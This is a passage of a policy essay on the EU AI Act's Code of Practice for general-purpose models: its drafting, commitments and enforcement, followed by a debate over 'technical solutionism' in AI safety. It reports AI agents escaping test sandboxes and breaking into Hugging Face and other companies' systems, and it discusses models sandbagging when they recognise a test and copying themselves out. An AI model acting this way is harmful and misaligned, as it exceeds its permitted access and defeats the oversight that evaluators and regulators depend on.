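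A company that signs the code can still be penalized under the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Nobody can fine a company for breaking the code itself, but a broken commitment would probably be the Commission's best evidence that the company had broken the Act.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, but a provider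 can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Farrell and Emborg cite an estimate that 11 providers worldwide had passed the threshold by August 2025.

Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the European one sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. It also names fundamental rights, which led to the most important dispute over the code.

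### Who held the pen

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, invited applications to help draft the code. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, including AI companies, trade associations, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups. They divided into four working groups covering transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical risk mitigation, and companies' internal governance.

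The chairs published a first draft on 14 November and received 354 written comments on it, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). A second draft followed on 19 December. The third, published on 11 March 2025, contained 16 commitments on safety and security, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The final text appeared on 10 July, two months late, and contained ten such commitments.

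Companies had better access to the chairs than most other participants. Everyone could speak at meetings and comment in writing, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes separate workshops for model providers, on the grounds that they would have to apply the code. The chairs later held a workshop for civil society too. When the final version came out, Axel Voss and other members of the European Parliament complained in a letter that nobody had consulted Parliament on significant late changes, although most providers had reportedly seen the full text. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quoted the letter.

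Nine of the code's thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the Safety and Security chapter.

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; Alexander Zacherl, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute and DeepMind |
| Technical mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal | Daniel Privitera, KIRA Center; Nitarshan Rajkumar, University of Cambridge |
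| Internal governance | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | Markus Anderljung, Centre for the Governance of AI; Anka Reuel, Stanford |

At least four of the nine have clear ties to the safety community. Bengio had advised the British institute. Anderljung directs policy and research at a centre that studies the risks of advanced AI. Rajkumar co-founded the British institute and Zacherl joined it very early, according to Siméon Campos in *The EU Code of Practice*. Privitera, who works on AI risk management in Germany, is arguably a fifth. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, is better known for criticising the political power of technology companies. Her group wrote the parts about who inside a company is responsible for risk.

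People outside the group of chairs also contributed. While drafting continued, Campos co-wrote *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025), which compares the third draft's safety measures with what companies were already doing. Such a comparison helps drafters answer the objection that a measure is impractical. It may also draw the text towards existing practice, since the companies' own safety frameworks were an important model for the code.

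The safety community therefore had more direct control over this text than over any of the American laws, where legislators and governors made the final decisions. But the chairs had to add detail to duties that the EU had already enacted, several of which were technical, and they could not create a regulator, a liability rule or a new penalty. The code's long list of tests is thus weak evidence of whether its authors thought tests were sufficient. The choices they made within those limits are better evidence of their views.

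### The ten commitments

The table sorts the commitments into technical, institutional and mixed measures, and counts studying a model as technical. The labels are again an editorial judgement.

| Commitment | What the company promises | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write down how it will judge and control risks, follow this, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy | Mixed |
| 2. Risk identification | List the model's systemic risks and describe how each could lead to harm | Technical |
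| 3. Risk analysis | Test the model, estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and keep watching after release | Mainly technical |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Set limits in advance and proceed only if the risks are within them | Mixed |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Install safeguards that can withstand attack | Technical |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model from thieves, insiders and its own attempts to escape | Technical |
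| 7. Model reports | Justify each release to the AI Office, with test results | Mixed |
| 8. Responsibility | Give named managers the authority and resources to handle risk | Institutional |
| 9. Serious incidents | Report them to the authorities within days | Institutional |
| 10. Documentation | Keep records for the AI Office and publish summaries where necessary | Mixed |

Only two of the ten are purely institutional. California's SB 53 has no purely technical provisions, so the code fits the critics' description much better on this count.

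### One risk from start to finish

Cyber offence, which the chapter defines as enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, shows how the commitments work together. Suppose a company is training a model that is unusually good at programming.

The company's framework must already contain a scale of risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be beyond the model's present ability. The lowest tier might cover a model that helps a beginner use known attacks, and the highest a model that breaks into well-defended networks unaided. The company must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. During training, the company runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a given amount of computation.

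The company carries out a full assessment before releasing the model. The chapter requires every signatory to cover cyber offence in this assessment. Staff write scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to shut down hospitals. They then collect evidence from past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews, and test the model.

The chapter's requirements for these tests respond to well-known weaknesses in evaluations. Testers must be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. They must reduce the chance that the model deliberately performs badly because it recognises a test. They also need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, and enough time to test it. The chapter gives 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most risks. The company combines the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

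The company then compares the estimate with its own limits, adding a safety margin in case the tests missed something or someone gets round the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the company may not proceed until it reduces the risk. It might block requests for attack code, or offer the model only to vetted security firms, and then repeat the assessment.

The company must also protect the model from theft. At a minimum, its security must withstand an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The chapter counts AI models among possible insider threats and lists sandboxes as a way to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere.

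By the day of release, the AI Office should normally have a report explaining why the company considers the risk acceptable. The report includes the test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can check the company's interpretation of the scores. One recommended arrangement within the company is for the executive who monitors risk not to run research or product development as well. Officials would then know that someone who isn't responsible for launching a product had examined the report.

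If the company later learns that the model played a part in a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days to tell the AI Office. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

These rules would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents more clearly than California's. The European chapter lists cyberattacks as a separate category and does not require injury. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* noted that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act.

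### Whether companies must assess harms to fundamental rights

The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. By the third draft, companies had to assess only four risks in every case, and harms to fundamental rights had moved to a second list for potential consideration. Rights groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that the change made assessing these harms optional even though the Act names fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk.

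The final text is a compromise. It still requires signatories to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. But signatories must also list other possible risks, drawing on five types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights. The examples include discrimination, risks to privacy and freedom of expression, concentration of power, and sexual images made without consent. The company then analyses the list and decides which risks are systemic.

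In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, welcomed the wider range of risks, including those to fundamental rights, as a sign that the drafters had listened to feedback. Voss and the other lawmakers still thought that the code narrowed the scope of the Act, while the industry group CCIA Europe complained that it was too prescriptive and went beyond the Act.

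A company must now consider discrimination, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind and stop there. The legal definition makes that conclusion easy to reach, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a weak model can also produce biased judgements of job applicants. The drafters had a reasonable legal argument for treating bias differently from risks such as automated hacking, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment.

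The argument is less convincing for a model that thousands of businesses build into their products, because a single bias could affect millions of people, and the Act mentions a model's reach as well as its abilities. The result also closely matches the critics' account, since three of the four risks that companies can't skip are long-standing concerns of the AI safety community, while companies decide for themselves whether the harms that rights groups emphasised deserve a full assessment. Rights get somewhat better treatment under the incident rules, because if a model's involvement leads to a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, the company must report it within 15 days, whether or not it had classed the risk as systemic.

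### Whether outsiders must test the model

The second dispute was about outside assessment of models. The third draft had a separate commitment to obtain independent outside assessments before release, unless a model was safe enough to be exempt. In the final text, the requirement moved to an appendix but remained compulsory. Independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions.

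The first exception is for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed. To use it, a company must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and that nothing else about it suggests a materially greater risk. The second exception applies if the company searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and still cannot find anyone qualified. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is practical because few people can test frontier models, but a company might also get no applicants because it offered unattractive terms.

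AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* defended the outside tests as an answer to longstanding concerns about companies. Partnership on AI also supported them, because independent results build trust and bring in wider expertise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) later used the provision to assess eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies that had not signed the code.

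A less prominent provision changes the balance of power more, by requiring signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. This access must cover the most capable version, including one with minimal safeguards, unless the model qualifies as no more dangerous than an earlier one. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face attack only on terms that OpenAI set. The provision would give researchers studying a released model some protection if the company disliked their results.

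The final text weakened the code's protection for whistleblowers. The third draft had contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who reported systemic risks to the authorities. In the final text, this became one of seven examples of a "healthy risk culture", which a company could try to show in other ways. The change may matter little, because the EU's whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act and the chapter leaves those rights intact. Still, the drafters demoted an institutional measure while keeping most of the detail on tests, although they may have thought that repeating existing law was the easiest thing to cut.

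### Who signed, and what they discuss

Most leading Western developers signed the whole code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer is on the list. The Act still applies to all of them if they offer their models in the EU.

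Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. CCIA Europe acknowledged that the final version streamlined the safety measures, but objected to the provisions on copyright complaints. Some companies evidently found it easier to promise tests for catastrophic risks than to accept obligations to the people whose work they had used. This lends some support to critics who think technical safety rules leave existing economic power mostly intact, though one partial signature and one trade group's statement are not much evidence.

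The signatories meet in a Taskforce that the AI Office chairs. At its third meeting, in March 2026, they discussed how to forecast when models would reach higher risk tiers and how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

The fourth meeting, on 17 July, dealt with a more contentious subject, the "marginal-risk" clauses in some safety frameworks. These clauses allow a company to develop more capable models because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reported that the AI Office wanted companies to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards. California's SB 53, by contrast, gives officials no way to object to such a clause as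 long as the company publishes it.

Because the companies that the code regulates help to settle what it means in practice, the Taskforce could let powerful companies set the standards themselves, which is the risk that Andrus and colleagues described. The safety community is also supplying some of the working documents, such as METR's (2025) safety framework template, which is free to copy and has headings that follow the code.

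### The AI Office starts to use its powers

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them. The AI Office spent that year holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as its first choice even now, with formal powers in reserve. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

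- demand information;
- demand access to a model and evaluate it;
- require a company to reduce a risk;
- have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled;
- impose fines.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model can bring a fine of 1 per cent or €7.5 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

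Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. The Office opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support its testing.

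The tone changed as more companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A week later Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

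Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that by October the Office had decided the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient and had asked both companies for information about their incidents. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases against both companies. Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) says these would be the first under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and that the decision to open them could slip into January. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

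The cases may fail on a point of law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Farrell and Emborg note that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore argue that the Act did not yet apply to the company's internal test.

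The code's signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to manage risks over a model's whole life, including development before release, and to report serious incidents throughout. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the law it explains. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that the same poor security also endangered models already on sale, or that a released model had been involved in an incident. Answers to the questions it sent in August about security and monitoring would help to establish this.

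### What a regulator adds to a technical text

Enforcement under the AI Act gives the tests legal consequences, even where their content stays the same. A company that ignores a bad result from a test under its own framework risks embarrassment, but under the Act that result becomes evidence for a regulator that can impose a large fine. The Commission can also make a company's promises binding. If a company under investigation offered to cut off its test environments from the internet, the Commission could make that offer a legal obligation.

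The Commission's power over release decisions matters even more. Under the code, each company sets its own risk limits and decides whether a model falls within them. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the Commission can reject the company's judgement, run its own evaluation and demand that the company take the model off the market. Public officials therefore make the final decision on how much risk is acceptable, as they would have under SB 1047. They also work under published rules, unlike the American officials who forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

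Several of these powers would be useful even if capability evaluations proved unreliable. The Commission learned of the attack on Hugging Face from an incident, and it can ask who knew what and when. It can also receive warnings from a company's staff. But to have a dangerous model withdrawn before anything goes wrong, it would need persuasive evidence of the danger, and most of that evidence would come from tests.

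The Office may not be able to do much of this testing itself. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, about a third as many as the British institute's technical staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Farrell and Emborg report that experts who helped draft the code wanted the Office's safety and compliance units to have nearly three times as many people as they had in mid-2025. Without the extra staff, officials will have to rely heavily on companies' own reports and on outside evaluators whom the companies choose.

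The chairs can take only limited credit for the powers behind their text, because the EU had created the regulator and its penalties before they started work. They also had to write a technical document, whatever they thought of institutions. Their clearest institutional choices were to separate risk management from product development, protect evaluators who publish unwelcome findings, and require companies to justify each release to a public authority. Each gives someone other than a product team a say in what happens to a model. The chairs could also have limited companies' discretion on fundamental rights, but they left that decision with the companies.

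## What critics and defenders say about the charge

People who accuse the AI safety community of technical solutionism may mean that its members believe technology alone can make AI safe, that they put most of their money and effort into technical research, or that the laws they support mainly impose technical measures. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. An engineer who thinks politics will decide the outcome may still study neural networks because she is good at it, and a campaigner who cares most about public accountability may end up with a law that requires testing. Both sides of the published dispute often switch between these claims without noticing.

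### Who decides what counts as safe

Lazar and Nelson made their case in 2023, soon after the British government had put £100 million into its AI taskforce. They wrote that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, described their target as a narrow technical approach. He gave more of the reasoning at the Stanford workshop that Valenzuela and Harding recorded. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

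1. "Safe" is a normative goal, so someone has to decide which harms count and who should have to bear the risk of them.
2. How much harm a system does depends on incentives and power as well as on its design.
3. Technical research alone can't settle who should decide, or change anyone's incentives.
4. A purely technical agenda is therefore inadequate for making AI safe.

Lazar did not want technical work to stop. He wanted researchers to combine it with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

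A defender can accept all of this and appeal to the division of labour. Nobody expects the chemists who develop a vaccine to decide who gets it first. On this view, the argument counts against the safety community only if governments treat technical researchers as their main source of advice about safety. That was a reasonable worry in 2023, when the British taskforce measured its progress by its staff's years of experience in frontier AI. It is less convincing for the EU's rules, which let public officials overrule a company's judgement about acceptable risk.

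Some technical researchers have found support for the critics in their own mathematics. At the Stanford workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT presented a result he had proved with Simon Zhuang. Suppose someone cares about several independent features of the world, but a system optimises a proxy that includes only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the system eventually makes things arbitrarily bad by that person's standards, because it keeps sacrificing the omitted features to improve the included ones. Hadfield-Menell then supposed that each feature matters to a different person. In that case, the proof implies that anyone the designers leave out will end up worse off, rather than just missing the benefits. People in the audience questioned whether real concerns are independent in the way the proof requires. If improving one feature also improves another, the omitted person may not be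 harmed.

The result gives a reason to include everyone, but it doesn't settle who should have the authority to include them. Anthropic ran into this problem when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a language model. The company trained one model on the rules that won enough agreement and another on its own rules. The two models performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's rules was slightly less biased on a standard test. But the researchers had decided how much agreement a rule needed, and Anthropic could decide whether to use the result in a product. When Google DeepMind researchers presented a similar project, the audience asked whether a leading developer could make its own rules democratically legitimate. Lazar and Nelson's argument still applies to experiments like these,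 because the company chooses whether to consult anyone.

### Casper and Byrnes on whether alignment is enough

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, criticised his own field in a 2025 essay. He defined alignment as getting AI systems to serve the goals of the people who operate them. He argued that alignment in this sense is enough for safety only if the combined effects of many systems cause no catastrophe and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. He doubted both conditions because he expected powerful AI to spread, as transformative technologies usually have, and some of its developers to be malicious or reckless.

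Casper compared AI with nuclear technology. Engineers have more or less solved the technical problem of making nuclear technology do what its owners want, since they can reliably build power stations that produce electricity and bombs that destroy cities. But the world remains in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. He concluded that the safety community should prioritize government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters. He expected this work never to end, because no discovery would remove the need for checks on the people who control AI.

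He had two explanations for the community's focus on alignment. Most of its members trained to solve well-defined technical problems, so they look for problems of that kind. The focus also suits technocrats. AI companies acknowledge that their products could cause a catastrophe but mostly describe the danger as one of alignment, and solving alignment could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions. These incentives are a good reason to be suspicious of how companies describe the risk, but they don't show that the companies are wrong.

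Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that his colleagues do not generally think a technical solution would be sufficient. He said that practically every alignment researcher he could think of talked about governance and competitive races all the time. He also noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had left technical research for policy, and that METR had grown out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Byrnes guessed that Open Philanthropy spent about as much on governance and outreach as on technical alignment, but admitted he didn't know the ratio.

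Byrnes also defended alignment research as necessary. To avoid extinction, he argued, people must either never build superintelligence or work out adequate safety practices and make sure that everyone who matters follows them. Some laboratories will study dangerous viruses without the best containment, but inventing better containment is still not a waste of time.

Casper answered that he was talking about actions rather than words. He thought large parts of the community, including most people who work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) or on deception by AI systems, act as if a technical solution were sufficient. He didn't object to alignment solutions existing, but he thought current methods were probably good enough and that further progress would speed up AI development and make misuse more dangerous.

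Byrnes called the point about actions circular. If Casper defined the safety community as the people doing technical alignment, their work could not show that the community neglected everything else. Another technical researcher in the discussion agreed with much of Casper's view and gave almost all their donations to AI governance, but did technical work because it suited their skills. That person would count as a solutionist by occupation despite believing the opposite.

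Byrnes had the stronger argument about what the community believes, but one participant defended something close to the view that critics attribute to it. This person argued that people can solve most coordination problems by being smarter, so AI that they could control or align would make most current worries about institutions obsolete within a few decades. They accepted that handing over to such systems would not be a purely technical matter. Casper replied that the argument seemed to depend on ordinary institutions losing control, which he thought unlikely, and that people could use it to justify harmful actions. Much of this disagreement is about forecasts. People who expect superintelligence to transform politics soon will value a law mainly for the extra time it provides, while those who think AI will spread gradually will want institutions that last.

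### Rules for models or rules for uses

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes the charge against public policy. It distinguishes harm, the damage people actually suffer, from hazards, which could lead to harm. If each company reduces the hazards in its own component, usually the model, the total harm may hardly change.

The essay's analogy is Hurricane Katrina. After the levees failed, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths, and better levees don't fix those problems.

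The essay finds the same narrowness in the British and American institutes. Their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 relied mainly on benchmarks already standard in the industry. Some of the British institute's safety cases rest on the argument that a model is too weak to cause large-scale harm, so they start from the model's capability. The essay recommends starting from a harm and working backwards to everyone who could help prevent it.

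A law about frontier models would reach only the developer, but many others can also act against sexual images made or shared without consent. A developer can stop its model from producing them. The people who compile training data can remove existing images, payment companies can refuse to serve the sites that sell them, and search engines can stop listing them. Organisations that work with victims know more than any developer about what counts as abuse. In 2025, Congress also required platforms to take such images down after a victim reports them.

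Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology makes this criticism from the perspective of system safety, an engineering field that studies the operators, managers and rules around a machine as well as the machine itself. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report, Dobbe (2025) argues that the report mistakes reliability for safety. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority, so reliability is not sufficient for safety. Reliability is also not necessary, because an aircraft can fly safely with an unreliable weather forecast if its pilots have live measurements and training for sudden changes.

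Dobbe therefore concludes that nobody can show a model to be safe without knowing where and how people will use it. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that many safety-critical settings should use simpler systems instead, an option that many proposals for better testing don't include. Dobbe also objected that the EU code's drafters had put technical and non-technical questions into separate working groups. That objection applies more to the drafting process than to the final code, because the final safety chapter contains both tests and rules about managers' authority.

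Supporters of model-level rules have a good reply, part of which appears in the Knight essay. Action during training or at release can reduce the risk from every later use, and developers have expertise and resources that governments lack. Some dangers also arise before a model is deployed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before there was a product or a customer. The essay proposes that businesses deploying AI assess the risks of their own uses, but that duty would have applied to nobody in this case. Only OpenAI could have tested the unreleased model or kept it off the internet.

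However, the same attack also supports Dobbe, because the failure was in how a laboratory ran its work. A more accurate score for the models' hacking ability would not have kept them inside the sandbox. A sensible law would put the duty on the developer, as model-level rules do, but cover the developer's staff, procedures and test environments as well as its models.

### Who gets to write the rules

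In *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety* (2025), Yulu Pi of the University of Warwick is more concerned with who governs AI than with where the rules apply. Pi describes three symptoms of solutionism: treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as inevitable, ignoring power, and leaving decisions to closed groups of experts. Treaties on nuclear weapons and ethical limits on embryo research show that societies can restrict research itself, and Pi wants the public to be able to decide against AGI.

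Of the critics' complaints, the one about inevitability describes the safety community's politics least accurately. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants development to stop, and Encode supports letting New York limit the computing power that companies use for training. The complaint may fit technical research better, since safety researchers at an AI company are unlikely to question in their daily work whether the company should exist.

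Pi repeats the charge that Dan Hendrycks had a conflict of interest over SB 1047, but that charge became much weaker when he gave up his equity. Pi also argues that many evaluation organisations get their money from the same sources as the policy institutes that recommend evaluations, and this wider point is harder to dismiss. In the rough estimates for 2025 in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70 per cent of the donations listed.

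Coefficient addressed one possible conflict of interest in October 2026, when it announced that by default it would donate its shares in for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it would not profit from policies that affect those companies. But it remains by far the largest donor, and applicants who want to study questions it finds unimportant have few other places to seek funding. The next largest source in 2026 may be the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million. That foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its funding is unlikely to reassure Pi.

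Pi contrasts the American institute's invitation-only gathering in San Francisco with the consultation before the 2025 Paris summit, which drew more than 10,000 contributions from citizens. Pi concedes that the Paris consultation mostly reflected European and American views. Wide consultation can also fail to change who has real influence, as the model providers' separate workshops on the EU code showed.

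### Doubts among technical researchers

David Krueger, who helped plan the British institute's early research, gave an economic reason for doubting technical solutions in a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He argued that safety costs money and protection from extinction is a common good, so no company has enough incentive to pay for it. He imagined a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that means 8,000 expected deaths, almost all outside the company. An owner who counted only the profit would go ahead, and Krueger thought that if many such systems existed, everyone would probably die quite soon.

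Better alignment could at first increase the pressure to release untrustworthy systems, a problem Krueger called the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell before it can be trusted. Human oversight also slows companies down. People in an organisation may take weeks to discuss a result that an AI system could act on in milliseconds, so a company that keeps people involved risks falling far behind one that doesn't.

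Even perfect alignment would leave open whose wishes the system followed. If it followed its developer's, power would be extremely concentrated, and if it followed every user's, the result might look more like anarchy. Krueger wanted much more technical work in support of governance. He said that researchers on fairness and ethics had relevant expertise, and that nobody in his own community seemed to understand them well. He also thought that people might have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time. That position would be hard to call solutionist, even by Selbst and colleagues' strict definition.

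Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, argued that no area of technical research is safe in itself. A model that does what its user wants can help the user build something dangerous. Tools for understanding a model help its developer improve it faster. Companies use almost every advance in alignment immediately, because customers pay for products that follow instructions. Critch concluded that researchers need an explicit "social model", an account of who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them.

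He thought faster development could sometimes be safer, for example if delay let a large stock of unused computing power build up for a later system to exploit, so he was not arguing for simply slowing everything down. He also warned that large alliances form by blurring words such as "safety", "alignment" and "security". The British institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" fits this warning quite well.

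One reader objected that some technical work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, is overwhelmingly good. Another replied that its value depends on publication, because research on removing a model's safeguards would help a disreputable company remove them if no one else knew how. By that reasoning, the White House made CAISI's tests less valuable when it paused the public reports, even though the testers' methods had not changed. A third reader accepted Critch's point but warned against using it as an excuse to abandon alignment research, since having stayed out of the field would be little comfort if AGI arrived without a plan.

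Some of this self-criticism has reached the institutions that test models. Krueger co-wrote the sociotechnical research agenda whose first author, Samuel Curtis, is listed at CAISI.

### What surveys show about belief

The best recent evidence on what AI safety leaders believe is the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, which covered 59 people who attended a meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety. It asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, and each person could choose up to three. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations were chosen most often. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14.

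The answers about risks were equally awkward for the critics. Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for instance to make an authoritarian state permanent. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, which alignment research is supposed to prevent.

The survey has two limitations. It asked where extra resources should go, so a respondent could consider technical research the most important field and still not choose it, because it already had more money. The sample was also selective. One commenter estimated that the invited groups represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety, and complained that the reading list had promoted the risk of human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the papers. The survey is good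 evidence that many leaders reject pure solutionism, but it provides little evidence about junior researchers.

Earlier studies give weaker support to the same conclusion. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), safety experts who were asked how to prevent disaster talked most about technical solutions, a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers did not think their field was on track to solve alignment. This is compatible with solutionism, since people who think the current technical approaches are failing may want different technical approaches. AE Studio drew roughly that conclusion from its survey.

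Surveys about the size of the danger are of limited use here because they don't measure which remedies people favor. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, while academics and engineers averaged above 3. This shows that safety researchers are unusually worried, but a very worried person might look to mathematics, a treaty or a ban for a solution.

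### Where the people and money go

Judging by its staffing, the AI safety field has not left politics to others. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. Over the long run the non-technical group had grown faster, by about 30 per cent a year compared with 21 per cent, although one reader of the figures thought that governance had recently fallen behind.

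Funding is less evenly divided between governance and technical work, or at least the division is harder to determine. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that recorded grants for governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Those totals do not show what it spends on policy, which it also funds. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for work that included law and international coordination. Unless its policy spending has grown at a similar rate, the balance has moved towards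 technical work since 2023, and Byrnes's guess about an even split would now overstate policy's share.

Other donors lean the other way. Jaan Tallinn, who funds much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists liability laws, speed limits on AI, committees with a veto, and off-switches among his priorities. Some spending is hard to classify. GovAI's mission, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, includes training people to fill the shortage of expertise inside governments. A critic could call this exporting the community's technical outlook, and a defender could call it building the public capacity that Casper asked for. Which of them is right depends on what these people do once they work in government.

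### What a law can prove

The table matches each claim with the evidence that bears on it.

| Claim | Most direct evidence | What work on laws and agencies adds |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: members think technology is enough | Surveys, interviews and published arguments | Little, because campaigners bargain and staff follow mandates |
| Effort: members mostly do technical work | Headcounts, grants and choices of career | Some, because lobbying takes years, but it leaves out everyone who stayed in research |
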